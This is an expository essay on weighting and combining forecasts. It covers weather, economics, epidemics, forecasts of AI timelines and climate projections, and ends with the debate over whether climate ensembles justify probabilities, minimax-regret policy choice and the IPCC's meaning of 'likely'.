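The AIFS still depends on physics indirectly, because its training data and daily starting states come from a physical model that fills the gaps between observations. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, AI-DOP, that removes this dependence. AI-DOP learns only from observations and starts each forecast from the latest 30 hours of them. It now runs daily in real time, and the system archives its forecasts with the observations. Forecasters can therefore build a record for AI-DOP and fit weights to that record, as they do for a physical model.

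A learned model might fail in conditions outside its training data. Zhang and colleagues seemed to confirm this in 2026, when they found that three learned models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and did so more when the record was broken by a wider margin. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues reply in *Beyond the record* (2026) that these models each gave a single forecast and had learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If the temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the best forecast of the average is 39 degrees, which is 3 degrees too low whenever 42 degrees occurs. Judged only on record-breaking days, even a perfect forecast of the average will seem to underestimate the extremes.

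A fairer test scores the probability an ensemble gave to a record, and counts false alarms as well as misses. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for record heat over land in 2022. They compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble, before and after statistical correction, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (one if the record was broken, zero if not).

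| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, uncorrected | – | 39–45% |
| Physical, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (learned) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (learned) | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column covers forecasts up to five days ahead. Correction alone reduced the physical ensemble's misses to the level of the learned ensembles, so most of its extra misses came from bias and too narrow a spread. The learned ensembles still had better Brier scores than the corrected physical ensemble.

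Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four learned ensembles also did better than the physical ensemble on record heat and cold at almost every range, but that their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. Both studies are good evidence that a learned model can be useful beyond the local record. They do not show that it would work in a much warmer climate, because a temperature that breaks the July record in London is ordinary in Baghdad, and the training data include both cities. The second study is only partly independent confirmation of the first, because both cover the same year.

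Forecasters can combine learned and physical models with fitted weights. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *TaiJi*, combined three learned models with two forecasts from ECMWF's physical model, one from a single detailed run and the other the average of its ensemble. A small neural network calculates separate weights for each place and forecast length from the current state of the atmosphere. In tests on 2020 data, the combination had smaller errors than any of its five members for nearly all of the eight quantities measured, up to ten days ahead. A version for tropical cyclones had about 10 percent less error in their predicted positions 36 hours ahead than a combination with equal weights.

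For winds, the learned models received more weight in the tropics and the physical forecasts more at high latitudes. The learned models also gained weight in whichever hemisphere had summer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the physical equations capture the large, orderly winds of the higher latitudes well, while learned models do better with tropical storms. These weights measure where each forecast is useful, not whether a model is correct.

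Physical models still have an advantage at longer range. In ECMWF's AI Weather Quest competition, teams submit real-time forecasts for three and four weeks ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) compared the best entry of each type with ECMWF's physical model over the first six months. Only MicroDuet, which corrects the output of that physical model, was significantly better for temperature, air pressure and rainfall at both ranges. The best purely learned model had a clear advantage only for rainfall. After the full year, ECMWF noted that combinations of complementary systems continued to do well.

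Physics therefore improves some forecasts, but forecasters can weight models without it as long as they keep observing outcomes. Weather forecasters observe thousands a day.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat in economics

Economic forecasters also learn how accurate they were, but only once a month or once a quarter. This shortage of data helps explain the forecast combination puzzle, the finding that simple averages of forecasts often beat averages with fitted weights. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, Stock and Watson named the puzzle in 2004.

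Simple averages of forecasts work better for some quantities than for others. In *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters*, Kenny, Genre and colleagues (2010) tested many weighting methods on forecasts collected by the European Central Bank. Few methods beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

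Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, studied forecasts of US growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968. They compared a simple average with fitted weights for each of the 6,648 sets of three forecasters who had made predictions for the same quarters more than 40 times. On the data used for fitting, the fitted weights necessarily did at least as well as the simple average. On new data, the simple average did better in about half of the sets.

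To explain this, one has to compare what the best weights could gain with what it costs to estimate them. Suppose two forecasters predict growth. Some of their error comes from shocks that nobody could have foreseen, with a variance of 1. Each forecaster also adds independent noise, with a variance of 0.5 for one and 0.7 for the other. The simple average then has a mean squared error of

1 + (0.5 + 0.7)/4 = 1.300

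The best weights, 58 percent for the better forecaster and 42 percent for the other, lower the error to 1.292. That is an improvement of only 0.6 percent, even though the worse forecaster's noise has a 40 percent larger variance. The unforeseeable shocks affect both forecasters equally, so no weighting can reduce the error they cause.

Estimating the weights adds error. If m forecasters have weights that add up to one, and T past cases are available to estimate them, the expected error rises by a fraction of about

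(m − 1)/T

With two forecasters and 40 quarters, this is 2.5 percent. It raises the error of the fitted combination to 1.324, which is worse than the simple average. The fitted weights would match the simple average only after about 155 quarters, or almost 39 years.

Elliott and Liao found that possible gains are usually small for larger groups too. They generated many random patterns of correlation among equally accurate forecasters whose errors tended to go in the same direction. In the great majority of patterns with four to eight forecasters, the best possible weights improved on the simple average by less than 5 percent. With seven forecasters and 100 past cases, having to estimate the weights makes the forecast 6 percent worse, which exceeds nearly all of the possible gains. With 200 cases, or 50 years of quarterly forecasts, the loss falls to 3 percent but still exceeds about 90 percent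 of the possible gains.

These calculations assume that each forecaster's accuracy stays constant. In practice it changes, which makes old data less useful and the simple average harder to beat. The other assumptions are more favourable to averaging. The US forecasters did have similar accuracy and positively correlated errors, but another group might include a few who are much better than the rest, or many who give almost the same forecast. Elliott and Liao worked out which patterns of correlation among equally accurate forecasters make the simple average perform worst. In these cases, the best strategy is to drop some forecasters and take a simple average of the others.

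Economists have also tried to use the current forecasts to set weights. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* gives less weight to forecasters who are far from the consensus, while pulling the weights towards those based on past accuracy. The method outperformed the standard alternatives on Walmart sales and US economic data. Its penalty for distance from the consensus resembles the much-criticized factor in Giorgi and Mearns' climate weights and has the same weakness, since a forecaster who disagrees with the others may know something they do not. But sales and economic figures arrive regularly, so economists, unlike climate scientists, can check whether the penalty helps.

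### Epidemic forecasting hubs

During an epidemic, forecasters get new data every week, but the process they are forecasting also changes quickly, because people change their behaviour and new variants of a virus spread differently from old ones. A forecasting hub collects predictions from many teams in a common format and combines them. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does this for influenza, with about 30 teams forecasting hospital admissions for the current week and the next three.

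The CDC combines the forecasts by taking their unweighted median. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, asked whether weights based on recent accuracy would have done better. For each week of three seasons, they weighted the teams by their scores over the previous two, four or six weeks, and combined the forecasts with a weighted median or a weighted mean. They capped each team's weight at 30 percent.

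The table shows the error of four of these combinations divided by the error of the unweighted median, so a number below one means weighting helped. The error is the weighted interval score, which penalizes forecast intervals that are wide or miss the outcome.

| Forecasts | Combination | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | Median, six-week weights | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
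| National | Median, two-week weights | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| National | Mean, six-week weights | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| National | Mean, two-week weights | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| States and territories | Median, six-week weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| States and territories | Median, two-week weights | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| States and territories | Mean, six-week weights | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
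| States and territories | Mean, two-week weights | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The median with six-week weights did better than the unweighted median in the first two seasons, nationally and for the states, so there was good reason to choose it in the autumn of 2024. It did worse at both levels in 2024–25, when admissions had several peaks and changed rapidly. Frutos and colleagues suggest that six-week weights adapt too slowly in such a season because they still favour the teams that did well before the change. The two-week weights did better that year, but for national admissions, the two-week median had been worse than the unweighted one in both earlier seasons.

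In every season and at both levels, at least one of the six weighted combinations beat the unweighted median. This is only limited evidence for weighting, because one of six may well do so by chance, and which combination won kept changing. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may be the best choice until a weighting method consistently beats it.

The choice between a mean and a median sometimes mattered more than the weights. In 2022–23, the weighted means of the national forecasts had two to four times the error of the unweighted median. A single extreme forecast can pull a mean far from the other forecasts but hardly moves a median. The European COVID-19 hub, described in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, also started with an equally weighted mean and switched to a median after a few months.

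Influenza forecasters cannot easily build a longer record, because the set of models changes from one season to the next. Each autumn, the CDC has to wait several weeks before it can calculate any weights, so it is least able to use them early in the season.

Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) examined similar results from the US COVID-19 hub in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. As Frutos and colleagues summarize them, weighting worked well for deaths, where the same models stayed accurate from week to week, but less well for cases, where the models' accuracy varied.

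Sometimes all the models fail together. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that in the growth phases of new waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95 percent intervals. Changing the models' weights cannot help much when none of them predicts the new wave.

### Questions with few or no past outcomes

Some questions have no useful record at all. An analyst might want to know whether a new technology will replace an old one within 20 years, or whether two countries will go to war. Suppose two models give such an event probabilities of 10 and 70 percent. If the second model has weight w, the combined probability is

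p = 0.10 × (1 − w) + 0.70 × w = 0.10 + 0.60w

The combined probability can therefore be anything from 10 to 70 percent, depending only on the weight given to each model. An analyst who reports 40 percent has weighted them equally, with or without a reason for doing so.

The outcome will provide some evidence about the models. If the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 0.70/0.10, or 7. If the event does not happen, the rule multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 0.90/0.30, or 3. The table uses the weight as a model probability, which assumes that one of the two models is correct.

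| Initial weight of the 70 percent model | Combined probability | Its weight if the event happens | Its weight if the event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 40% | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 64% | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Even after the event happens, someone who began with a weight of 0.10 on the second model still considers the first slightly more probable, while someone who began with 0.90 is almost certain of the second. One outcome is not enough to make them agree. It also comes too late to help with the original question, and it helps with the next one only if the same models apply.

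Predictions that can be checked earlier are more useful because they can change the models' weights years before the final outcome is known. Suppose the 70 percent model also gives each of five milestones an 80 percent chance of happening within three years, and the 10 percent model gives each of them 40 percent. Each milestone that happens doubles the odds in favour of the 70 percent model, and each one that doesn't divides them by three. If four happen and one doesn't, the odds are multiplied by 2⁴/3, or about 5.3. If the models started with equal weights, the 70 percent model now has a weight of 0.84. If neither model has changed its forecast of the final event, the combined probability rises from 40 to 61 percent.

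This calculation treats the milestones as independent within each model. If one breakthrough would bring about all of them, five successes provide little more evidence than one. Milestones that are equally likely under both models do not change the odds, however many there are.

Models that extrapolate a trend often have this last problem. Suppose one model predicts that a quantity will double every year without limit, and another predicts nearly the same growth at first but with a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting value.

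| Years from the start | Unlimited growth | Growth with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two forecasts differ by only 3 percent, which ordinary measurement errors could easily hide. An analyst whose five years of data fit both models well might still be unable to tell which to trust for year 15. A physical reason for the ceiling, such as a limited supply of some material, would help more than another year of data on the trend.

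The analyst also chooses which models to include. If the analyst adds a third model that gives the event a probability of 1 percent, and weights all three equally, the combined probability falls from 40 to 27 percent. Weather forecasters make the same choice, but they can check their record to see whether adding the model improved the forecasts.

Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on such choices. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast of when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra combined six estimates of the computing power needed to train such a system. One started from the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, one from the computation performed by animals' nervous systems over all of evolution, and one from the size of the human genome. The other three extrapolated from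 existing neural networks, with different assumptions about how long the training tasks would have to be.

The highest estimates were more than a trillion times the lowest, so the weights mattered a great deal. Nobody had ever trained such a system, so Cotra had no record to fit the weights to and chose them by judgement. The brain estimate received 5 percent, the evolution and genome estimates 10 percent each, and the three neural network estimates 20, 30 and 15 percent. The remaining 10 percent went to none of the six. The neural network approach received 65 percent in total, but would have received 50 percent if the six estimates had been weighted equally, and 25 percent if the four approaches had been.

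The original forecast gave roughly even odds that such a system would exist by about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved this date to about 2040, partly because she had come to find one of the lower neural network estimates more plausible. Some of the estimates can be partly tested, because a training run that uses more computing power than an estimate requires without producing such a system counts against that estimate. It will take much longer for training runs to become large enough to test the highest estimates.

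The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that AI systems use computing power so differently from brains or evolution that the biological quantities on the list give no information about when such a system will arrive. If he is right, no choice of weights for those estimates would improve the forecast.

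## Whether ensemble results should be turned into probabilities

Climate scientists have to report something to governments even when they cannot justify probabilities for their models. Some researchers think the scientists should report only a range or a set of possible outcomes. Others defend probabilities under certain conditions. Manski would choose policies without using probabilities.

### Reporting only a range

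In *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (2007), Stainforth, Allen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imperfection in climate models. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which constants and parameterizations to use, and ensembles can explore it. Model inadequacy means that no available combination of these would reproduce every relevant aspect of the climate. For example, the models of 2007 generally lacked a carbon cycle and simulated hurricanes poorly.

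Weighting the models cannot correct their inadequacy, because weights only divide trust among the models in the ensemble. Stainforth and colleagues compare the problem to that of a lifelong resident of Spain visiting South Africa. The visitor may expect different speed limits but still wrongly assume that cars drive on the right, and better weights for the possible speed limits would not correct that assumption.

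They also object to comparing models that all fit badly. Suppose one model's average differs from the observations by 5 standard errors and another's by 7. If errors follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 160,000 to one in favour of the first model, although both are clearly wrong. Researchers can get more even weights by assuming larger errors or comparing fewer quantities, but Stainforth and colleagues consider both approaches misleading. They call weighting "futile" as long as all the models are far from adequate.

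Some researchers would report the range of results instead of probabilities, treating it as a lower bound on how wide the uncertainty could be. In one experiment with 408 versions of a model, doubling carbon dioxide changed winter rainfall around the Mediterranean by anything from −28 to +20 percent. More versions, or models with more processes, would probably widen this range. The number of versions near each value depends on how researchers designed the experiment, so it can't be used as a probability.

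A range can also be too wide, because other evidence may count against the models at its ends. This happened with the CMIP6 models that had the highest climate sensitivity. Stainforth and colleagues would exclude a model whose result depends mainly on a process it cannot represent, or one that is much worse than the best available model.

The best reply to their argument is that some climate forecasts now have a track record. *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models* (Dethier 2023) cites a study by Hausfather and colleagues, which found that models dating back to the 1970s had predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature well. This is good evidence for projections of global temperature, but it does little to support probabilities for Mediterranean rainfall. Stainforth and colleagues already had more confidence in the global temperature projections because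 simpler methods gave consistent results.

### Parker's requirements

Parker (2010), in *Whose Probabilities?*, defends a middle position, under which scientists may turn ensemble results into probabilities if they meet three requirements:

1. Ownership: the probabilities express what some scientist or group actually believes.
2. Justification: the scientists have good reasons for those beliefs.
3. Robustness: the probabilities do not change much under other reasonable assumptions.

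Katzav, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, use a test of ownership that they credit to Parker. Scientists should ask whether they believe what a probability distribution implies. If their caveats are so serious that they do not, the distribution does not fully represent their uncertainty.

Jiang and colleagues' projection for 2100, with its 90 percent interval from 2.12 to 3.34 degrees, illustrates all three requirements. To adopt this projection as their own judgment, they would have to consider 19 to 1 fair odds against a value above 3.34 degrees. They could not make those odds conditional on one of their 37 models being correct, because nobody knows whether one is.

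The projection is only partly justified, because the tests of the method provide little evidence about how well it works for 2100. Choosing different model runs changes the projection little, but taking the warming estimate from a different source changes it more. If the upper half of each distribution is roughly half a bell curve, the chance of passing 3 degrees is about 20 percent with Jiang and colleagues' estimate and 10 percent with the IPCC's, so a planner who cares about that threshold cannot treat either figure as settled.

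Parker and Risbey (2015), in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, require a report of uncertainty to be faithful and complete, and criticize probabilities that are more precise than the evidence warrants. A vaguer statement, such as that warming will probably be between 1.7 and 3.4 degrees, would meet these requirements more easily than a precise probability. The statistician Rougier puts more weight on personal responsibility, and advises climate scientists who want to help policymakers to answer the question, own the judgement and be coherent.

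Scientists who have no definite degree of belief may be unable to state a probability as their own. Katzav and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks one model is better than another but has no idea whether either is good. Interviewers can still ask experts for probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* points out that this lets experts allow for known flaws in the models. But experts who must give a number will do so even if it is more precise than their actual belief.

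### Possibilities without probabilities

Possibilists think that a climate model's result usually shows only that an outcome is possible. The philosopher Gregor Betz argued in 2007 that scientists should not give policymakers precise probabilities of future climate, and later extended the argument to model predictions in general.

Katzav's *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* gives probably the best argument for this view. Scientists know many of the models' successes and failures, but they also need to know what each failure implies for a forecast. They have to work this out mainly with the models themselves, whose reliability is in question, so they cannot say how far a probability based on the models might be wrong.

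Katzav's example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. Models from around 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if researchers added about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. Nobody had a well-supported estimate of how this insensitivity affected the models' forecasts. The share of models forecasting a collapse under ordinary conditions would have been close to zero, but that was poor evidence that the probability of a collapse was close to zero.

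Possibilities also express ignorance better than probabilities do. The probabilities that warming will and will not pass 2.5 degrees must add up to 100 percent, so raising one lowers the other, but both outcomes can be fully possible. Katzav would sometimes also rank possibilities by how remote they are, which gives policymakers more information than an unordered list.

Critics reply that possibilists must explain which possibilities to take seriously, since almost anything is possible in some sense. Katzav proposes counting an outcome as possible if it is consistent with knowledge that approximates "the basic way things are". This test excludes outcomes that conflict with well-established physics, but scientists can still disagree about which of their other beliefs count as such knowledge.

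Dethier objects that possibilism is especially uninformative about extremes. Even if models were random draws from the full range of outcomes, it would take 14 to have an even chance of including an outcome with a 5 percent probability (1 − 0.95¹⁴ is 51 percent). A possibilist who relies on ten models will miss such an outcome about 60 percent of the time. Someone who fits a probability distribution to the same ten models can at least estimate how likely it is.

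This is a good objection to inferring what is possible only from the models' results. But possibilists can look for extremes in other ways, as British researchers did when they constructed extreme scenarios of sea-level rise. The tail of a fitted curve also depends on the curve's assumed shape, and ten models are too few to test that assumption well.

### Differences between models as evidence

Dethier's main argument for probabilities concerns how scientists use ensemble results before publishing. In *Ensembles as Evidence, Not Experts*, Dethier points out that a single model gives a number but no information about how uncertain that number is. Several models give some information about this, because the more their results differ, the less one should trust their average. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how confident to be.

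Scientists lose this evidence if they carry only the average into the next calculation. Suppose five models forecast warming of 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 3.0 and 4.4 degrees, and flood damage is proportional to the square of the warming. The average forecast is 2.8 degrees, which gives damage of 7.8 units. Calculating the damage for each model and then averaging gives 8.6 units. Using only the average forecast therefore underestimates the expected damage by about 9 percent, because it ignores how much more damage the hottest outcome would cause.

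Dethier compares replacing probabilities with a range of possibilities partway through an analysis to rounding in the middle of a calculation. Scientists may round their final answer to avoid false precision, but rounding at every step introduces errors. Similarly, they might use probabilities until the last step and then publish only a range.

The studies of how much greenhouse gases contributed to past warming support this comparison, because their methods were generally more accurate on test data when they accounted for differences between models. These studies rely on climate models for the pattern of warming, so a strict possibilist would have to say that they show only what greenhouse gases might have contributed.

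Possibilists can also carry a range through a calculation, which in the flood example gives possible damage of 4.0 to 19.4 units. They cannot calculate the expected damage of 8.6 units, which depends on giving each model a probability of one fifth. Dethier is right that scientists need probabilities to calculate an average outcome, but that does not make the probabilities accurate, and the tests on past warming cannot show whether they are accurate for 2100.

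Dethier takes Katzav and Betz to argue that models are untrustworthy because they contain idealizations, and replies that all scientific models contain them. Katzav says this misdescribes the objection, which is that nobody can estimate how much the particular flaws of climate models distort their forecasts. Dethier accepts that whether this can be estimated is partly an empirical question, so the answer may be different for global temperature than for a collapse of ocean currents.

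### Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret

Manski would stop combining climate models' forecasts and compare policies under each model separately. The regret of a policy under a model is how much more it costs than the best policy for that model:

regret(policy, model) = cost(policy, model) − lowest cost(model)

The minimax-regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret over all the models is smallest. Suppose a government must choose between moderate and rapid cuts in emissions. The costs below are in trillions of dollars and include both the cuts and the damage from warming.

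| Model | Cost of moderate cuts | Cost of rapid cuts | Regret of moderate cuts | Regret of rapid cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low warming | 40 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Medium warming | 70 | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| High warming | 130 | 95 | 35 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | | 35 | 30 |

Minimax regret, which does not require weighting the models, favours rapid cuts because their largest regret is 30, compared with 35 for moderate cuts. Weighting the three models equally would favour moderate cuts, whose average cost is 80, compared with 81.7 for rapid cuts. With equal weights on the low- and medium-warming models, rapid cuts have the lower average cost only if the high-warming model has a weight above 36 percent.

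Comparing policies by their largest regret also solves the problem of copied models. Adding a second copy of the high-warming model would raise its share of the ensemble to half and lower the average cost of rapid emissions cuts, but it would not change any policy's largest regret.

However, the choice can depend on which models are on the list. If the government leaves out the high-warming model, moderate cuts are cheaper under both remaining models and so have no regret. If it keeps all three and adds a model with very little warming, under which moderate cuts cost 25 and rapid cuts cost 65, the largest regret of rapid cuts rises to 40, and the government would again choose moderate cuts under the rule. Climate scientists would face the same issue in deciding whether to list the CMIP6 models with a sensitivity above 5 degrees.

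The choice also depends on which policies are considered. Suppose the government adds the option of making no cuts, which would cost 32 under low warming, 85 under medium and 200 under high. The largest regret of rapid cuts rises to 38, so the choice switches to moderate cuts, even though nobody would choose to make no cuts. Many decision theorists consider such a reversal irrational. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) aim to improve actual decisions and do not value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake.

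DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, applied the rule to six climate models and seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent a year, which set how much less future costs count than present ones. They calculated the best policy for each of the 42 combinations of model and rate, added a policy of no cuts, and compared the regrets of all 43 policies.

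They repeated the calculation with nine sets of assumptions about the costs of cuts and the damage from warming. The rule always chose a policy designed for a discount rate of 2 percent, and the chosen policy kept peak warming below 2 degrees in seven of the nine cases. It was always the best policy for one of the three models that warm most per tonne of carbon. These results come from a very simple model of the economy, but they show how strongly the warmer models can influence the choice even without weights.

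*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses a longer list of 100 combinations of climate and economic components from published work. It also ranks policies by their largest regret, and finds that allowing for uncertainty about the models favours faster emissions cuts. A longer list makes the result less likely to depend on one omission, but the list still contains only published components.

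DeCanio and colleagues think the rule could help people who disagree accept a common policy. Someone who believes the high-warming model and someone who believes the low-warming one can both see how far each policy would be from their own best choice. This is attractive when nobody can justify weights, though people who disagree about the weights may also disagree about the list.

Dominitz and Manski acknowledge this problem. They see no justification for assuming that one of the six climate models is correct, and they want a less sharp division between models that are on the list and those that are not. Each model would get a degree of membership from 0 to 1, and the degrees would not have to add up to one. The planner would multiply each regret by the model's degree of membership. If the high-warming model has a degree of 0.8 and the others 1, the largest weighted regret of moderate cuts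 falls from 35 to 28, and the planner chooses moderate cuts instead of rapid ones.

They also allow for the possibility that no listed model is correct. The planner has to set limits on how well or badly each policy could turn out in that case. The planner also has to choose the degrees of membership by judgement. These are not probabilities, but the policy can depend on them just as it can depend on weights.

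### What the IPCC means by "likely"

The IPCC publishes probabilities but often adjusts them using expert judgement. Its likelihood scale defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" as at least 90 percent. It rates the quality and agreement of the evidence on a separate confidence scale, from very low to very high.

The IPCC's 2013 report made its long-term temperature projections roughly as follows:

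1. Fit a bell curve to the climate models' results.
2. Find the range that contains the central 90 percent of the curve.
3. Call that range "likely" instead of "very likely", because the models may share errors that their spread does not reveal.

The last step can greatly increase the chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose the central 90 percent of the curve runs from 2 to 4 degrees. Taken literally, the curve gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance that warming will exceed 5 degrees. If the same range has a probability of only 66 percent, a bell curve fitted to it is 1.7 times as wide, and the chance rises to about 1 in 35. Both curves are consistent with the word "likely", which covers any probability from 66 to 100 percent and does not specify the shape of the curve.

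The IPCC makes similar adjustments to estimates of past warming. In its 2013 report, it concluded that greenhouse gases had likely caused between 0.5 and 1.3 degrees of warming from 1951 to 2010. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) describes how the IPCC reached this conclusion. It took the smallest range that covered the 90 percent intervals from two studies, rounded to a tenth of a degree, and lowered the label from "very likely" to "likely" to allow for other sources of error.

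These intervals differ in meaning. A Bayesian 90 percent interval has a 90 percent probability of containing the true value, given the data and the prior. A classical 90 percent interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value 90 percent of the time in repeated use. For human-caused warming by 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave 0.89 to 1.17 degrees and a classical one gave 0.92 to 1.30. The IPCC combined these with a third study and called the range from 0.8 to 1.3 "likely".

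Dethier concludes that the IPCC's term "likely" expresses how compatible a claim is with the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the best method available. It does not express a frequency or anyone's degree of belief. This lets the IPCC summarize studies that use different statistics, but a planner cannot simply multiply the IPCC's 66 percent by the cost of an outcome, as one could with an ordinary probability.

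The IPCC's adjustment makes its statements more robust by Parker's standard, because a vague probability is compatible with several methods. Ownership is harder to establish, and Dethier quotes Rougier and Crucifix's remark that the IPCC's reports are valuable but "no one owns the judgements in them". Katzav's objection also still applies, because the experts who lower a range from "very likely" to "likely" cannot reliably calculate how large the correction should be.

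Even so, the correction is better than treating the models' spread as the whole uncertainty, but it helps only if people who use the projections take it into account. Katzav and colleagues point out that researchers who study the effects of climate change usually take their inputs from within the models' range. A flood planner who relies on such studies may not prepare for anything outside that range, even though the IPCC's wording allows up to a one-in-three chance that the real climate will fall outside it.
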